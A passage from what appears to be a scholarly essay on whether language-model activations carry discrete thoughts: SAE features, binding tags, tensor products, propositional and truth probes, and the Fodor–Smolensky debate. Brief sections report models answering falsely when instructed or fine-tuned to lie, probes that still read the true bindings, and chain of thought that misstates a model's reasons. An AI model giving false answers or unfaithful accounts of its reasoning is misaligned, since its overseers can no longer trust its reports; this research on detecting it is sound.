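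Agreement between runs is a better test. Roughly half of the features Gerasimov and colleagues found in the trained GPT-2 were stable across runs. When they repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, even though SAEs on the random network could still get high explanation scores.

### Circles and curves

Every method so far assumes that a feature is a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines features that span several dimensions. Such a feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes divides it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. The paper gives the latitude and longitude of places as an example of a feature that can be divided.

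Engels and colleagues' best-known example of a feature that doesn't split into independent one-dimensional parts is the days of the week. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order. With Monday at (1, 0) and each later day 51.4 degrees further round, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Neither coordinate has a meaning by itself, and the two aren't independent, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. The circle is convenient for arithmetic because "two days later" is always a turn of 103 degrees. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models use them for this kind of arithmetic.

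An SAE cannot give a position on a circle, so it has to cover the circle with separate directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how five types of SAE handled such shapes at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They found curved arrangements there for days, ages, temperatures and colours. Individual features responded to short, overlapping stretches of a curve. On the curve for years, most SAEs had some features for the final digit, which were active once every ten years, and others for the decade. An SAE might therefore list 1987 as "ends in 7" and "1980s", though the model may represent it as a single position on the curve. Bhalla and colleagues point out that different runs can divide the same curve in "different but equally valid" ways. This could explain some of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found, but nobody has measured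 how much.

Curves also raise a problem for discreteness, because if every point on a curve meant something slightly different, nothing would mark where one thought stopped and the next began. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the weekday circle is continuous in this sense. They moved the activation around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how a late layer responded. The response hardly changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly between them.

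The circle is real, but the model seems to use only seven points on it, one for each day. To test whether the points in between represent the time of day, Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}". Changing the time moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. An irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as the time did. Pushing the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event, but pushing it in a direction off the circle that separates late from early changed the prediction by one or two hours. The activations also clustered around the seven days in tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages.

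Bhalla and colleagues found that moving the activation from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's answers smoothly. The choice of layer may explain the difference, since Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes when they intervened near the end of the network. By then the model may be selecting among candidate output words, and an activation that mixes two of them can make sense.

Weekdays are an easy case because there are only seven of them, but quantities are harder. In an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to silently count the characters in each line of a text. At the end of a line with 40 characters, the J-lens showed "forty", along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". These tokens could reflect a single imprecise thought about the line's length or several competing exact ones. The J-lens is badly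 suited to distinguishing these possibilities because it can only output separate tokens.

Even if a model's representation of length is a single imprecise thought, it could still be separable from other thoughts. A model could represent a length of about forty characters together with the topic of the text, and either could change without the other. Thinking about the length could then be sharply distinct from thinking about the topic, even though there would be no sharp line between thinking "forty" and thinking "forty-one".

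### What the lists leave out

If the variance that SAEs miss consists of features nobody has listed yet, larger dictionaries should keep reducing it, and for GPT-2 they do. Leask and colleagues' largest dictionary had 128 times as many features as their smallest, and its squared error was 58% lower, with only slightly more features active at a time. Some of the added features, such as "make sure", are clearly meaningful. But the improvement shrinks quickly, and the last doubling removed only about 6% of the remaining error. These results are compatible both with a long tail of rare features and with variation that no list of directions describes well.

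Choosing the decomposition that explains the most variance can also mean choosing one that another run is less likely to reproduce. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison at layer 7 of GPT-2, one of the older SAEs, which penalise total feature strength, left 17% of the variance unexplained, and 81% of its features were stable. A TopK SAE with about the same number of active features left only 11% unexplained, but only 52% of its features were stable.

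The J-lens leaves out far more, since the J-space holds at most 10% of an activation's variance. To measure its share of individual concepts, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about {concept}", subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and approximated the result with 16 J-lens vectors. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. Variance is proportional to squared length, so this part is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, but most of what distinguishes one concept from another is still outside the list of words.

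The list of words isn't unique either, because it depends on how many J-lens vectors a researcher allows. For the same activation, a limit of 16 would yield a shorter list than the usual limit of 25. Gurnee and colleagues call their limit "somewhat arbitrary", though they based the usual 25 on how many vectors seem to be meaningfully active at once.

### The strong feature hypothesis

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence for the weak hypothesis is good and that the strong one is speculative. SAEs have found many directions with clear meanings, but Smith warns that this doesn't show that everything else in the network is like them.

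Smith criticizes the assumption that the world is already divided into simple concepts. It is unclear whether "dog" is simple or a compound of breeds, or whether a network should have separate features for "dog" and "greyhound". A bigger dictionary would not settle these questions. As Smith notes, following the researcher Leo Gao, an SAE with unlimited room could learn one feature for every activation it sees, and so reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single feature. This would be a result of the dictionary's size and would not be evidence about the network, so it would not confirm O'Brien and Opie's claim that every pattern has exactly one content, even though it would seem to.

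Smith also doubts that a direction has a fixed meaning that we can infer from the inputs that activate it. In small Pythia models, some features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural when the model was processing relative clauses, but their top-activating inputs across a whole dataset suggested something narrower. So two researchers could agree on how to divide an activation into parts and still disagree about which thought a given part is.

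Finally, Smith borrows the idea of tacit representation from Dennett. A chess program may always move its knights legally although nothing in it stands for the rule, because the rule is implicit in how all its parts work together. If much of a model's knowledge is tacit in this way, a complete list of its features would still not explain what it does. This is a strong objection to trying to make models safe by checking every feature. It is a weaker objection to the claim that occurrent thoughts are discrete, because a rule that a system merely follows is more like a standing belief or a skill than an occurrent thought.

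### Which disagreements matter

Many of the differences between dictionaries are in how finely they divide features. "There is a dog in the garden" doesn't contradict "there is an animal in the garden", and anyone who knows that dogs are animals can infer the second from the first. Feature splitting is usually like this. Chanin and colleagues found one SAE with separate features for tokens starting with "L" and "l", and they see nothing wrong with that, since both features are easy to identify. "Blue square" is also easy to translate into "blue" and "square". Paulo and Belrose suggest thinking of features in general as categories that can be divided further.

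This reply works for the question of what an activation represents, but it doesn't settle how many thoughts the model has. A model that represents a blue square has one active feature at a coarse grain and two at a finer one, so anyone who wants to count its thoughts has to choose a grain first. The reply also doesn't make absorption acceptable, because "starts with S, except in 'short'" isn't a coarser or finer version of a sensible category.

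Convergence is the better reply where it holds. If half of GPT-2's features reappear in nearly every run, and these are the ones that matter most to its predictions, the choice between runs may make little difference to the main contents of an activation. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of many runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the features most likely to reappear to start a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. But convergence is limited evidence, because SAEs that share a bias will agree on its results. If there is room for a "blue square" feature, training favors it in every run.

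In the remaining cases, which resemble tilted grids, two runs find the same region but choose different axes for it. One response is to look for whole regions instead of axes, as the block-sparse featurizer, a method from 2026, does. It works like an SAE, except that each item in its dictionary is a block, a small space of, say, three dimensions. For each activation, the method chooses a few blocks and reports a position within each. The whole weekday circle can then be a single item, with Tuesday as a position in it, and two runs that find the same block can differ only in how they label its axes.

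*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested the method on artificial data with 128 known features, half straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and helices. Each activation was a sum of four features. The best-matching block explained 77% of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36% for the best-matching feature of an ordinary SAE. Grouping the SAE's features after training raised its score to at most 65%. The blocks were fairly consistent across ten random starts, but some features were split between two blocks in some runs. Making overlapping blocks compete reduced this splitting considerably.

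Jerpelea and Ananthram made the artificial test easy by matching the number of active blocks to the number of active features and making the blocks just large enough for the largest shape. Nobody knows the right settings for a real network. When they applied the method to two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were still spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few at once to see the expected effect on the model.

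## Whether the recovered features add up to propositions

Even if researchers agreed on the correct list of features for every activation, a list might include "Paris", and having Paris in mind is not the same as thinking that Paris is in France. Ramsey and colleagues were concerned with thoughts that can be true or false, such as Clouseau's thought that the hotel is closed. Such a thought has a structured content, called a proposition. "The dog bit the postman" and "the postman bit the dog" express different propositions using the same concepts. The thinker also has an attitude to the proposition, such as believing it, supposing it for the sake of argument, or wanting it to be true.

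Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to recover both the propositions a system represents and its attitudes toward them. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in an AI system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system that represents a war may believe that one has started or have the goal of starting one.

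### Red squares and blue circles

If an activation is just a sum of features, a picture of a red square and a blue circle gives red + square + blue + circle. A picture of a blue square and a red circle gives the same sum, because order doesn't matter in addition. This ambiguity, called the binding problem, would remain even if the four feature directions were perpendicular, with no interference between them, and an SAE recovered every feature's strength perfectly. The SAE's list of features would be correct for both pictures, so it would not show which one the network was representing.

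A network could avoid the problem by having a feature for each combination, like the "blue square" feature that a large dictionary tends to learn. This is plausible for common combinations, but covering every pairing of a thousand things with a thousand properties would require a million features, and the network could not represent a combination it had never learned. Chalmers allows that some SAE features may represent whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, but he rules out that all propositions are represented this way.

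Smolensky (1990) proposed a more general solution in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. Each item, or filler, has a vector, and so does the role it fills. The network binds a filler to a role by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and the resulting products make up the tensor product of the two vectors. It represents several bindings at once by adding their tensor products.

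In the example, the colours can be the fillers and the shapes can be the roles. Let red be (1, 1), blue (1, −1), square (0.6, 0.8) and circle (0.8, −0.6). Each binding takes four units. The first two hold the colour's first entry multiplied by each of the shape's two entries, and the last two hold the colour's second entry multiplied by each of the same two entries.

| What the units represent | Activation |
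|---|---|
| Red square | 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Blue circle | 0.8, −0.6, −0.8, 0.6 |
| Red square and blue circle | 1.4, 0.2, −0.2, 1.4 |
| Blue square and red circle | 1.4, 0.2, 0.2, −1.4 |

The two pictures now have different activations. Multiplying the first picture's activations by the square's vector again gives the square's colour. The dot products of (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4) with (0.6, 0.8) are both 1, so the result is (1, 1), which is red. Doing the same with the circle's vector gives (1, −1), which is blue. Each binding can be read without error even though both involve all four units.

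This works because the square's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the circle's vector, so the blue disappears. If the two shape vectors had length 1 but were 60 degrees apart, their dot product would be ½, and reading the square would give red plus half of blue. In general, when the roles have equal lengths, each wrong filler's weight relative to the right one is the cosine of the angle between its role and the one being read.

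Smolensky proved that recovery can still be exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. To recover a filler, one multiplies by a vector whose dot product is 1 with that filler's role and 0 with all the other roles, instead of multiplying by the role itself. If square is (1, 0) and circle is (½, 0.87), the vector (1, −0.58) does this for the square. A trained probe for "hotel" avoided interference from "train" in the same way. But two dimensions allow only two linearly independent roles. With more roles than dimensions, the roles are themselves in superposition, and recovering one filler can bring in parts of others.

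The choice of roles matters as well. In one of Smolensky's examples, the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", and a network adds the representation of "ab" to that of "cd". The sum is the same as for "ad" and "cb". Suppose a network uses the roles "subject" and "predicate" and has two thoughts at once, that the hotel is closed and that the train is late. The sum would be the same if the thoughts were that the hotel is late and that the train is closed. A scheme that can represent any one proposition may therefore fail when a second is present, as in Clouseau's inference. The roles have to show which items go together, as "colour of the square" does.

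Tensor products also need many units. The product of a 64-entry filler and a 64-entry role has 4,096 entries, so using the whole width of a mid-sized language model would provide only 64 linearly independent roles. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky distinguishes this limit on how many bindings a network can maintain from the number it can create at once, which depends on how much binding machinery it has.

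The mathematics shows that propositional structure can survive superposition, though Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that parts recovered this way are not causes. The mathematics doesn't show that trained networks use tensor products, and the language models researchers have examined seem to do something simpler.

### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts that said Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. The weights can supply the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the link between Bob and Thailand has to be in the activations because it was invented for the text.

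Feng and Steinhardt hypothesize that the model adds matching tags, called binding vectors, to items that belong together. The activation at "Alice" is then a vector for Alice plus the first name tag, and the activation at "France" is a vector for France plus the first country tag. Bob and Thailand get the second pair of tags. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

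To test this in LLaMA-30B, they estimated the difference between the first and second country tags by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the activation at the first country and subtracted it from the activation at the second, which should swap the tags without changing the countries. The model answered according to the text at least 99% of the time before the swap and at most 3% of the time afterwards, as expected if it now placed Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. Swapping the name tags had the same effect. Swapping both kinds restored accuracy to at least 97%, since the tags then matched again. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

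This is good evidence that bindings are separable, because the experimenters changed who lived where without changing the people or the countries. The tags also seem fairly general. In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original tags with tags from other tasks. Accuracy was 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes and 80% with tags from one about fruit, compared with 88% with the original tags and 33% for guessing. Tags from short biographies gave only 47%, and the model seemed to use a different method of binding for one question format.

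The tags vary continuously. Feng and Steinhardt found that many weighted combinations of tags also work as tags, but if two tags are too close together, the model confuses the pairs and its accuracy falls to about 50%. So the propositions can be distinct even though the vectors that separate them come from a continuous space.

Language models can bind by addition, without Smolensky's multiplication, because each word's token position has its own activation. If the model added the two names, the two countries and all four tags into one vector, the sum would be the same whichever country went with Alice. In this case, the proposition that Alice lives in France is therefore carried by a relation between the activations at "Alice" and "France", and is not a component of any single activation. Someone who applied an SAE to each position separately could recover every feature, including the tags,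 and still miss the proposition unless they compared the tags.

The model may not combine everything at the last token, where it has to produce its answer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested a similar question with stories in which objects move in and out of as many as seven boxes. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes did not consistently find the contents of all the boxes in the last token's residual stream. The probes could have missed information that was there, but the result is what we would expect if the model leaves most bindings at earlier positions and retrieves only those it needs.

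Later work suggests that binding depends on more than a single tag. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. It found that the models partly identify a pair by its position among the other pairs, which works well near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. They supplement this with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word it goes with, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item. Because several mechanisms can support the same binding, removing one need not remove the proposition.

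In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui report a structure closer to Smolensky's roles. They found a small linear subspace organised like a grid, with a cell for each combination of entity and relation, from which the model retrieves the matching attribute. A grid like this can keep Alice's home separate from her job, which a tag that only marks what goes with Alice can't do by itself.

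### Reading out whole propositions

If a model's bindings are regular enough, one should be able to decode complete propositions. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported progress toward this in the models BART and T5. Linear probes could decode the current properties and relations of entities in a story, and changing the representations changed the text the models generated. But Chalmers points out that such methods require a separate probe for every proposition, so researchers can't use them to find propositions they haven't already thought of.

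In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built propositions out of their parts instead. They used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2, and texts that gave the country, job and favourite food of two people, six propositions in all. They applied four probes at each token, one each for names, countries, jobs and foods. Each probe could also return no match.

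Feng and colleagues then had to match each name with its attributes. They erased the difference between the tags and calculated which small joint changes to a name and an attribute would make the model link the two. This gave them 50 dimensions, out of 5,120, that contain most of the binding information. For every country, job or food, their method picks the name whose activation is most similar within these dimensions. If it finds "Laos" and the closest name is "Alice", it reports that Alice lives in Laos.

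They fitted the probes using simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of the stories. They also asked the model about the texts. An exact match means getting all six propositions right with no extras. The overlap score is the number of propositions in both the probe's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. If one of the probe's six propositions is wrong, the score is 5/7, or 0.71.

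| Text | Exact matches, probes | Exact matches, asking the model | Overlap, probes | Overlap, asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Most of the probes' failures on the harder texts seem to come from misidentifying words rather than binding them incorrectly. Feng and colleagues report how often each of the four word probes found exactly the right set of names, countries, jobs or foods. If the probes' errors were independent, all four would be right together on about 68% of the English stories and 35% of the Spanish ones, and even perfect binding could not raise the rate of exact matches above those figures. When Feng and colleagues replaced their 50 dimensions with 50 random ones, the overlap score on the templates fell to 0.33, the score one gets by recognising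 every word but assigning half the attributes to the wrong person.

More strikingly, the probes were more accurate than the model's answers when the model was led to answer falsely. When Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the template texts, exact matches from asking the model fell from 100% to 7%, but the probes still got 98%. They also trained a version of the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. Its answers had no overlap with the truth, while the probes' output had an overlap of 0.68, though their exact matches fell to 9%. A list of propositions inferred only from the model's answers would have been wrong in both cases.

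*Legible Failures* (2026) found something similar for ordinary mistakes, which the model had not been told or trained to make. Across 14 models, a probe identified the right binding about 20 percentage points more often than chance on questions the model got wrong. Editing the activations repaired some of these errors. But the probe was barely better at detecting errors than a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over possible answers, and the difference could have been due to chance. Some of the hidden information was therefore also apparent in the model's uncertainty.

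These probes recover less of a proposition than their output suggests. In Feng and colleagues' test, each attribute has only one possible relation to a person, so detecting "Italy" is enough for the method to report that somebody lives there. The method would not distinguish "Laura lives in Italy" from "Laura has never lived in Italy". It also had trouble with three people, because the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second person from the third. The decoded propositions also don't include an attitude, such as belief or disbelief. The model might represent that Alice lives in Laos in the same way whether the text was a news report, a novel or a statement it treated as a lie.

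### Directions for truth

One might distinguish believing a proposition from merely understanding it by looking for something in the activation that marks it as true. Researchers usually fit a linear probe to separate a model's activations on true statements from those on false ones. These probes often work on topics they weren't trained on. *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained probes on Llama-2-13B-chat, using 400 questions for each. On new datasets, the best probe achieved 92% of the accuracy of probes trained directly on those datasets.

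It is less clear what such a direction represents. "Paris is in France" is true, likely to appear in print, widely believed, and what a well-informed speaker would say, while "Paris is in Italy" is none of these. A probe trained on such pairs could pick up any of the four properties, or how often the two place names occur together. Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that some probes did worse than chance on negated statements fits this last possibility, because "Paris is not in Italy" is true but combines two names that don't usually occur together.

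Beliefs, unlike truths, can also be false. If a model mistakenly takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia, a probe for its beliefs should mark "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. The researchers train the probe on what is actually true, so they would count this as an error and adjust the probe to avoid it. On questions the model gets right, a probe for belief and a probe for truth should give the same results, so high accuracy can't distinguish them. The model's mistakes could, but identifying those requires other evidence of what it believes, and its answers may be unreliable, as in the model trained to answer falsely in Spanish.

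In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like, each a matter of degree. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work well on language models. Economists can find out how likely a person thinks something is by offering bets, but a language model can't receive a payout, and money may not motivate it.

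Each requirement can be read as excluding a rival explanation. Accuracy excludes states that have little connection to how things are. Coherence means that the state should respect logic and probability, so a model that gives "Paris is in Italy" a probability of 0.1 should give its negation 0.9. A measure of which words occur together would fail because it would give both sentences a low score. Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work for geography, arithmetic and everything else, which excludes a collection of cues that each work for one topic. Use means that the state has to affect the model's output, which excludes information that a probe can read but the model does not use.

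A representation of a character's beliefs could still meet most of these requirements. A model writing the lines of a well-informed detective may have a coherent representation of the detective's beliefs, use it constantly, and represent those beliefs the same way on every topic. This representation would differ from the model's own beliefs only where the detective is wrong and the model isn't. A truth probe alone can't settle whether a model has beliefs of its own besides those of the characters it writes.

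In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Some critics say that the models can't have beliefs because all they do is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and people track the truth partly because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. Likewise, a model might represent whether sentences are true because this helps it predict text.

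Even with a perfect truth direction, a model would still face the binding problem, because it would have to bind each attitude to its content. Suppose one activation carries both "the hotel is closed" and "the train is running", along with one mark for truth and one for falsity. If the model simply adds these together, the sum doesn't determine which proposition the model treats as true. The model could avoid this by putting each mark at the end of its own sentence, as it puts each tag on its own word, or by treating the proposition as an item and "true" as its role. Smolensky's products allow the second option because the result of one binding can be an item in another.

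There is less evidence about attitudes other than belief. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was in Python, two readouts could distinguish the imagined language from the real one. *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces*, a study of smaller models published on its author's website, compares how models handle what is true in reality and in an alternative such as a picture. In every model, the components that contributed most to the real answer had no overlap with those that contributed most to the alternative answer. But a simple direction from "real" to "alternative" worked no better than a random direction could by chance, so the difference between supposing and believing may not be a single feature.

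### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers wants to go beyond individual cases to what he calls thought logging, in which a second system would record as many of an AI system's attitudes as possible over time. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 would win, and then the goal of making that move.

Like Goldstein and Levinstein, he places occurrent attitudes in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. A complete log of dispositional attitudes might be infinitely long, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or pigs can fly, and so on for every other alternative. Listing only occurrent attitudes is one way to keep the log finite.

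Thought logging is close to a practical version of propositional modularity. A log needs separate entries, so thought logging is possible only if a system's thoughts can be listed one by one. Chalmers would also like the log to show which earlier attitudes substantially helped form each later one. Such a log would show whether Clouseau concluded that the butler was lying because of his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, if there is a fact to record.

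It is unclear what a log of a language model's occurrent thoughts should include. The activations at earlier token positions remain available while the model processes later ones, so after a long story the model may have hundreds of bindings it could retrieve. All of them are occurrent if being in the activations is enough. But if the model must also be using a thought now for it to be occurrent, most of them are more like Clouseau's memory that the hotel is closed before he draws on that memory.

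Chalmers finds that current methods each provide only part of a log. Probes can detect propositions, but training them requires knowing the truth about the subject, and there is usually no such check for a system's goals. Causal tracing corrupts a model's activations and then restores them one part at a time to find where the model retrieves a fact, but it handles only one chosen fact at a time. SAEs can reveal contents nobody was looking for, but these are mostly concepts rather than propositions. The J-lens has a similar limitation because it produces single tokens. Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, already consists of sentences and can include goals and probabilities, but it often misstates the reasons for an answer and leaves out much of what led to it.

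Chalmers suggests combining SAEs with something like Feng and colleagues' binding method. The SAE would find the concepts, and the binding dimensions would show which ones belong together. This seems the most promising route, but it would need tags that work for more than a few relations, and a way to find attitudes. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

### Whether propositions are the right units

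A log made of sentences might also misdescribe a system that doesn't think in anything like sentences. Suppose one network stores the answer to whether "Paris is in France or pigs can fly" is true and looks it up. Another looks up where Paris is and then applies a general rule about "or". The two networks could have identical lists of standing beliefs, even though they work differently and would make different mistakes. A log of occurrent thoughts would show the difference, because only the second network would have an intermediate entry for Paris being in France.

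Maps are a harder case. A pin on a chart that puts a ship 3 miles east and 4 miles north of the harbour also represents that the ship is 5 miles away, that it is further north than east, and much else. Nobody added these propositions one at a time, and removing one would change others. Chalmers accepts that a map-like state isn't an attitude to a sentence-like proposition, but he counts it as a generalized propositional attitude because it represents the world as being a certain way and can be wrong. On his view even a thermostat has such attitudes, because it represents the current temperature and has a target.

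This makes the idea of a propositional attitude broad enough to fit almost any network, but such attitudes need not be discrete in the way Henry's belief about the keys is. Some language-model representations do resemble maps. A single position on the weekday circle fixes that it is Tuesday, that tomorrow is Wednesday and that Friday is three days away, so counting these as three thoughts would divide up one state. The links between Alice and France and between Bob and Thailand are more like separate sentences, since each has its own tags, and in a text about three people one can swap two people's homes without changing the third's. Smolensky took a similar middle position in 1990, holding that what a network processes can often be usefully described in symbols, even though the network mostly does not process it by following symbolic rules step by step.

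## Whether a superposed component can be a cause

When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags on two countries, LLaMA-30B answered as if Alice lived in Thailand, so one part of an activation seems to have effects of its own. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, had already raised an objection that would rule this out. When a network adds several vectors, its units hold only the sum. According to the objection, the original vectors therefore don't occur in the network, so they can't cause anything. If so, an activation could carry two thoughts without either causing anything, and propositional modularity would fail for occurrent thoughts as well as for stored beliefs.

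### Parts that never occur

Fodor and McLaughlin were criticising Smolensky's explanation of systematicity, the fact that people who can think that Jack loves Jill can also think that Jill loves Jack. On the classical theory, which Fodor had defended with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, a thought consists of symbols much as a sentence consists of words. Writing "Jack loves Jill" requires writing "Jack". Likewise, the symbol for Jack is present whenever the thought is, so mental processes can move it to another position. Fodor and Pylyshyn challenged connectionists to explain systematicity without giving the parts of a thought a causal role. They expected connectionists either to fail or to describe the hardware on which a classical mind runs.

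Smolensky offered tensor products as a way to avoid both outcomes. In the earlier example, the activation for a red square and a blue circle together was (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, 1.4). In either shape's own pattern, every unit is at plus or minus 0.6 or 0.8, so neither pattern occurs while the network represents both shapes. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, a University of Maryland dissertation that defends the classical theory, objects that "counterfactual causes cannot have actual effects", meaning that a pattern that would have occurred in other circumstances can't cause anything in the actual ones.

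If the objection is sound, it applies to far more than tensor products. When "hotel" and "train" had the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), their sum was (1.42, 0), in which neither direction's pattern occurs. A probe could still read each feature exactly, but on this objection neither feature would count as a cause. Separability would therefore not support the claim that occurrent thoughts are independent causes.

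Eric Lormand (1991) rejects the premise, arguing in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* that models like Smolensky's do contain symbols with other symbols as parts, which would make them a new kind of classical system. Most other replies try to show that a component can have effects even if it is not present in the way a written word is.

### The notes of a chord

Smolensky compared superposition to a musical chord. When a pianist plays three notes together, the air at the listener's ear has only one pressure at any instant, and a graph of that pressure over time doesn't look like the graph of any single note. Each note still has its own effects, since the listener can hear it.

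Tetzlaff accepts this about sound but denies that vectors resemble sound waves. By the physical law of superposition, waves in the same place don't alter one another, so all three waves are really there, even if the graph doesn't show them separately. A vector counts as a sum only because of its mathematical relations to other vectors, which may never have occurred in the network. Tetzlaff compares it instead to a recording of the chord on magnetic tape. The tape has one magnetic pattern, and no single note's pattern is on it. Equipment can recover the notes, but this shows only that the tape encodes them. If every possible chord were assigned an arbitrary number, the number would also encode the chord's notes without having them as parts.

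Tetzlaff adds that if the component vectors really were present, Smolensky would merely have built a classical machine "in a wave-like substrate". That would be a problem for Smolensky, who wanted an alternative to the classical theory, but it would help someone who argues that occurrent thoughts are discrete.

The contrast between waves and vectors also looks weaker when a loudspeaker plays the chord. The speaker's single cone makes one complicated movement, yet the listener hears three notes. We can say that three waves are in the air because something tuned to one of them responds in the same way whether or not the others are there. Summed activations have this property too, as long as the next step is a weighted sum. A unit with the weights (0.71, −0.71) receives an input of 1 when "train" has strength 1, with or without "hotel". The comparison fails once a nonlinear function such as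 a ReLU makes the effect of one component depend on another. Whether a component acts independently therefore depends on the part of the network that receives the sum.

Some connectionists, including van Gelder, appealed instead to how the sum was produced. A designer could require that the components occur first and that the network build the sum from them, roughly as happens in a transformer's residual stream. Tetzlaff replies that the same sum would behave the same way if it had arisen by accident. That seems right, so a component's origin can't settle whether it acts now.

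### Matthews's defence

Matthews (1997), in *Can Connectionists Explain Systematicity?*, argues that Smolensky's account survives the classicists' recent objections but fails for other reasons. According to Tetzlaff, the defence relies on Fodor's own standards. Fodor holds that a science is committed to whatever its explanations and generalisations essentially mention. He also holds that a science should count a property as a cause if, under one of its causal laws, having that property is enough, in the right conditions, to bring about some kind of event, as with a sail's being an airfoil. Smolensky's explanations essentially mention component vectors, so by these standards the components seem to exist and to have effects. Matthews also points out that Fodor accepts causes at many levels, so a component could be a cause even if individual units do all the causing at a lower level.

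Tetzlaff answers that an explanation can need the components without treating them as causes. The example is a network that exchanges the two halves of a structure in a single step, and the coloured shapes allow an even simpler version. A network can turn a red square and a blue circle into a blue square and a red circle just by reversing the signs of its last two units, which changes (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, 1.4) into (1.4, 0.2, 0.2, −1.4). Understanding why this exchanges the colours requires knowing the vectors for red and blue. But the network never produces either vector, and it would reverse the same two signs whatever it was representing. Tetzlaff also thinks that something that doesn't exist can't be a cause at any level.

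Matthews (1994), in *Three-concept monte*, had complained that the classicists accept only explanations of a kind that classical models can provide. But Tetzlaff's verdict on the sign-reversing network seems fair, since nothing in that network responds to red in particular. A different network could pass the same activation to a unit with the weights (0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4). That unit's input is 1 when the square is red and 0 when it is blue, whatever colour the circle is, so in this network the red square makes a difference to what happens next.

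The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson had similarly suggested that even if a component isn't itself a cause, the fact that an activation has that component might be one. Tetzlaff objects that a mechanism can respond only to local physical properties, and that having a certain component isn't one, any more than being within 200 yards of a school is. But the overload alarm in a lift responds to the total weight of the passengers, although no single passenger weighs that much. Likewise, the unit that detects red squares responds to a weighted sum of four activations, which is as local and physical as the activations are.

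However, a weighted sum responds to a component's reading, which can differ from its strength. In the earlier network with three directions in a plane, "hotel" and "train" at full strength gave a "hotel" reading of only ½. A later unit that took this reading as input would respond to the strengths of both components. Superposition in the narrow sense, with overlapping directions, can therefore make two components less independent as causes even when a better decoder could separate them.

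### The wiring picks out the parts

Fodor and McLaughlin had also objected that a vector has no unique decomposition. The activation (1.42, 0) is the sum of the "hotel" and "train" vectors, but it is also the sum of (1, 1) and (0.42, −1), and of infinitely many other pairs. If all these decompositions are equally good, it is hard to see why the components of any one of them should be causes.

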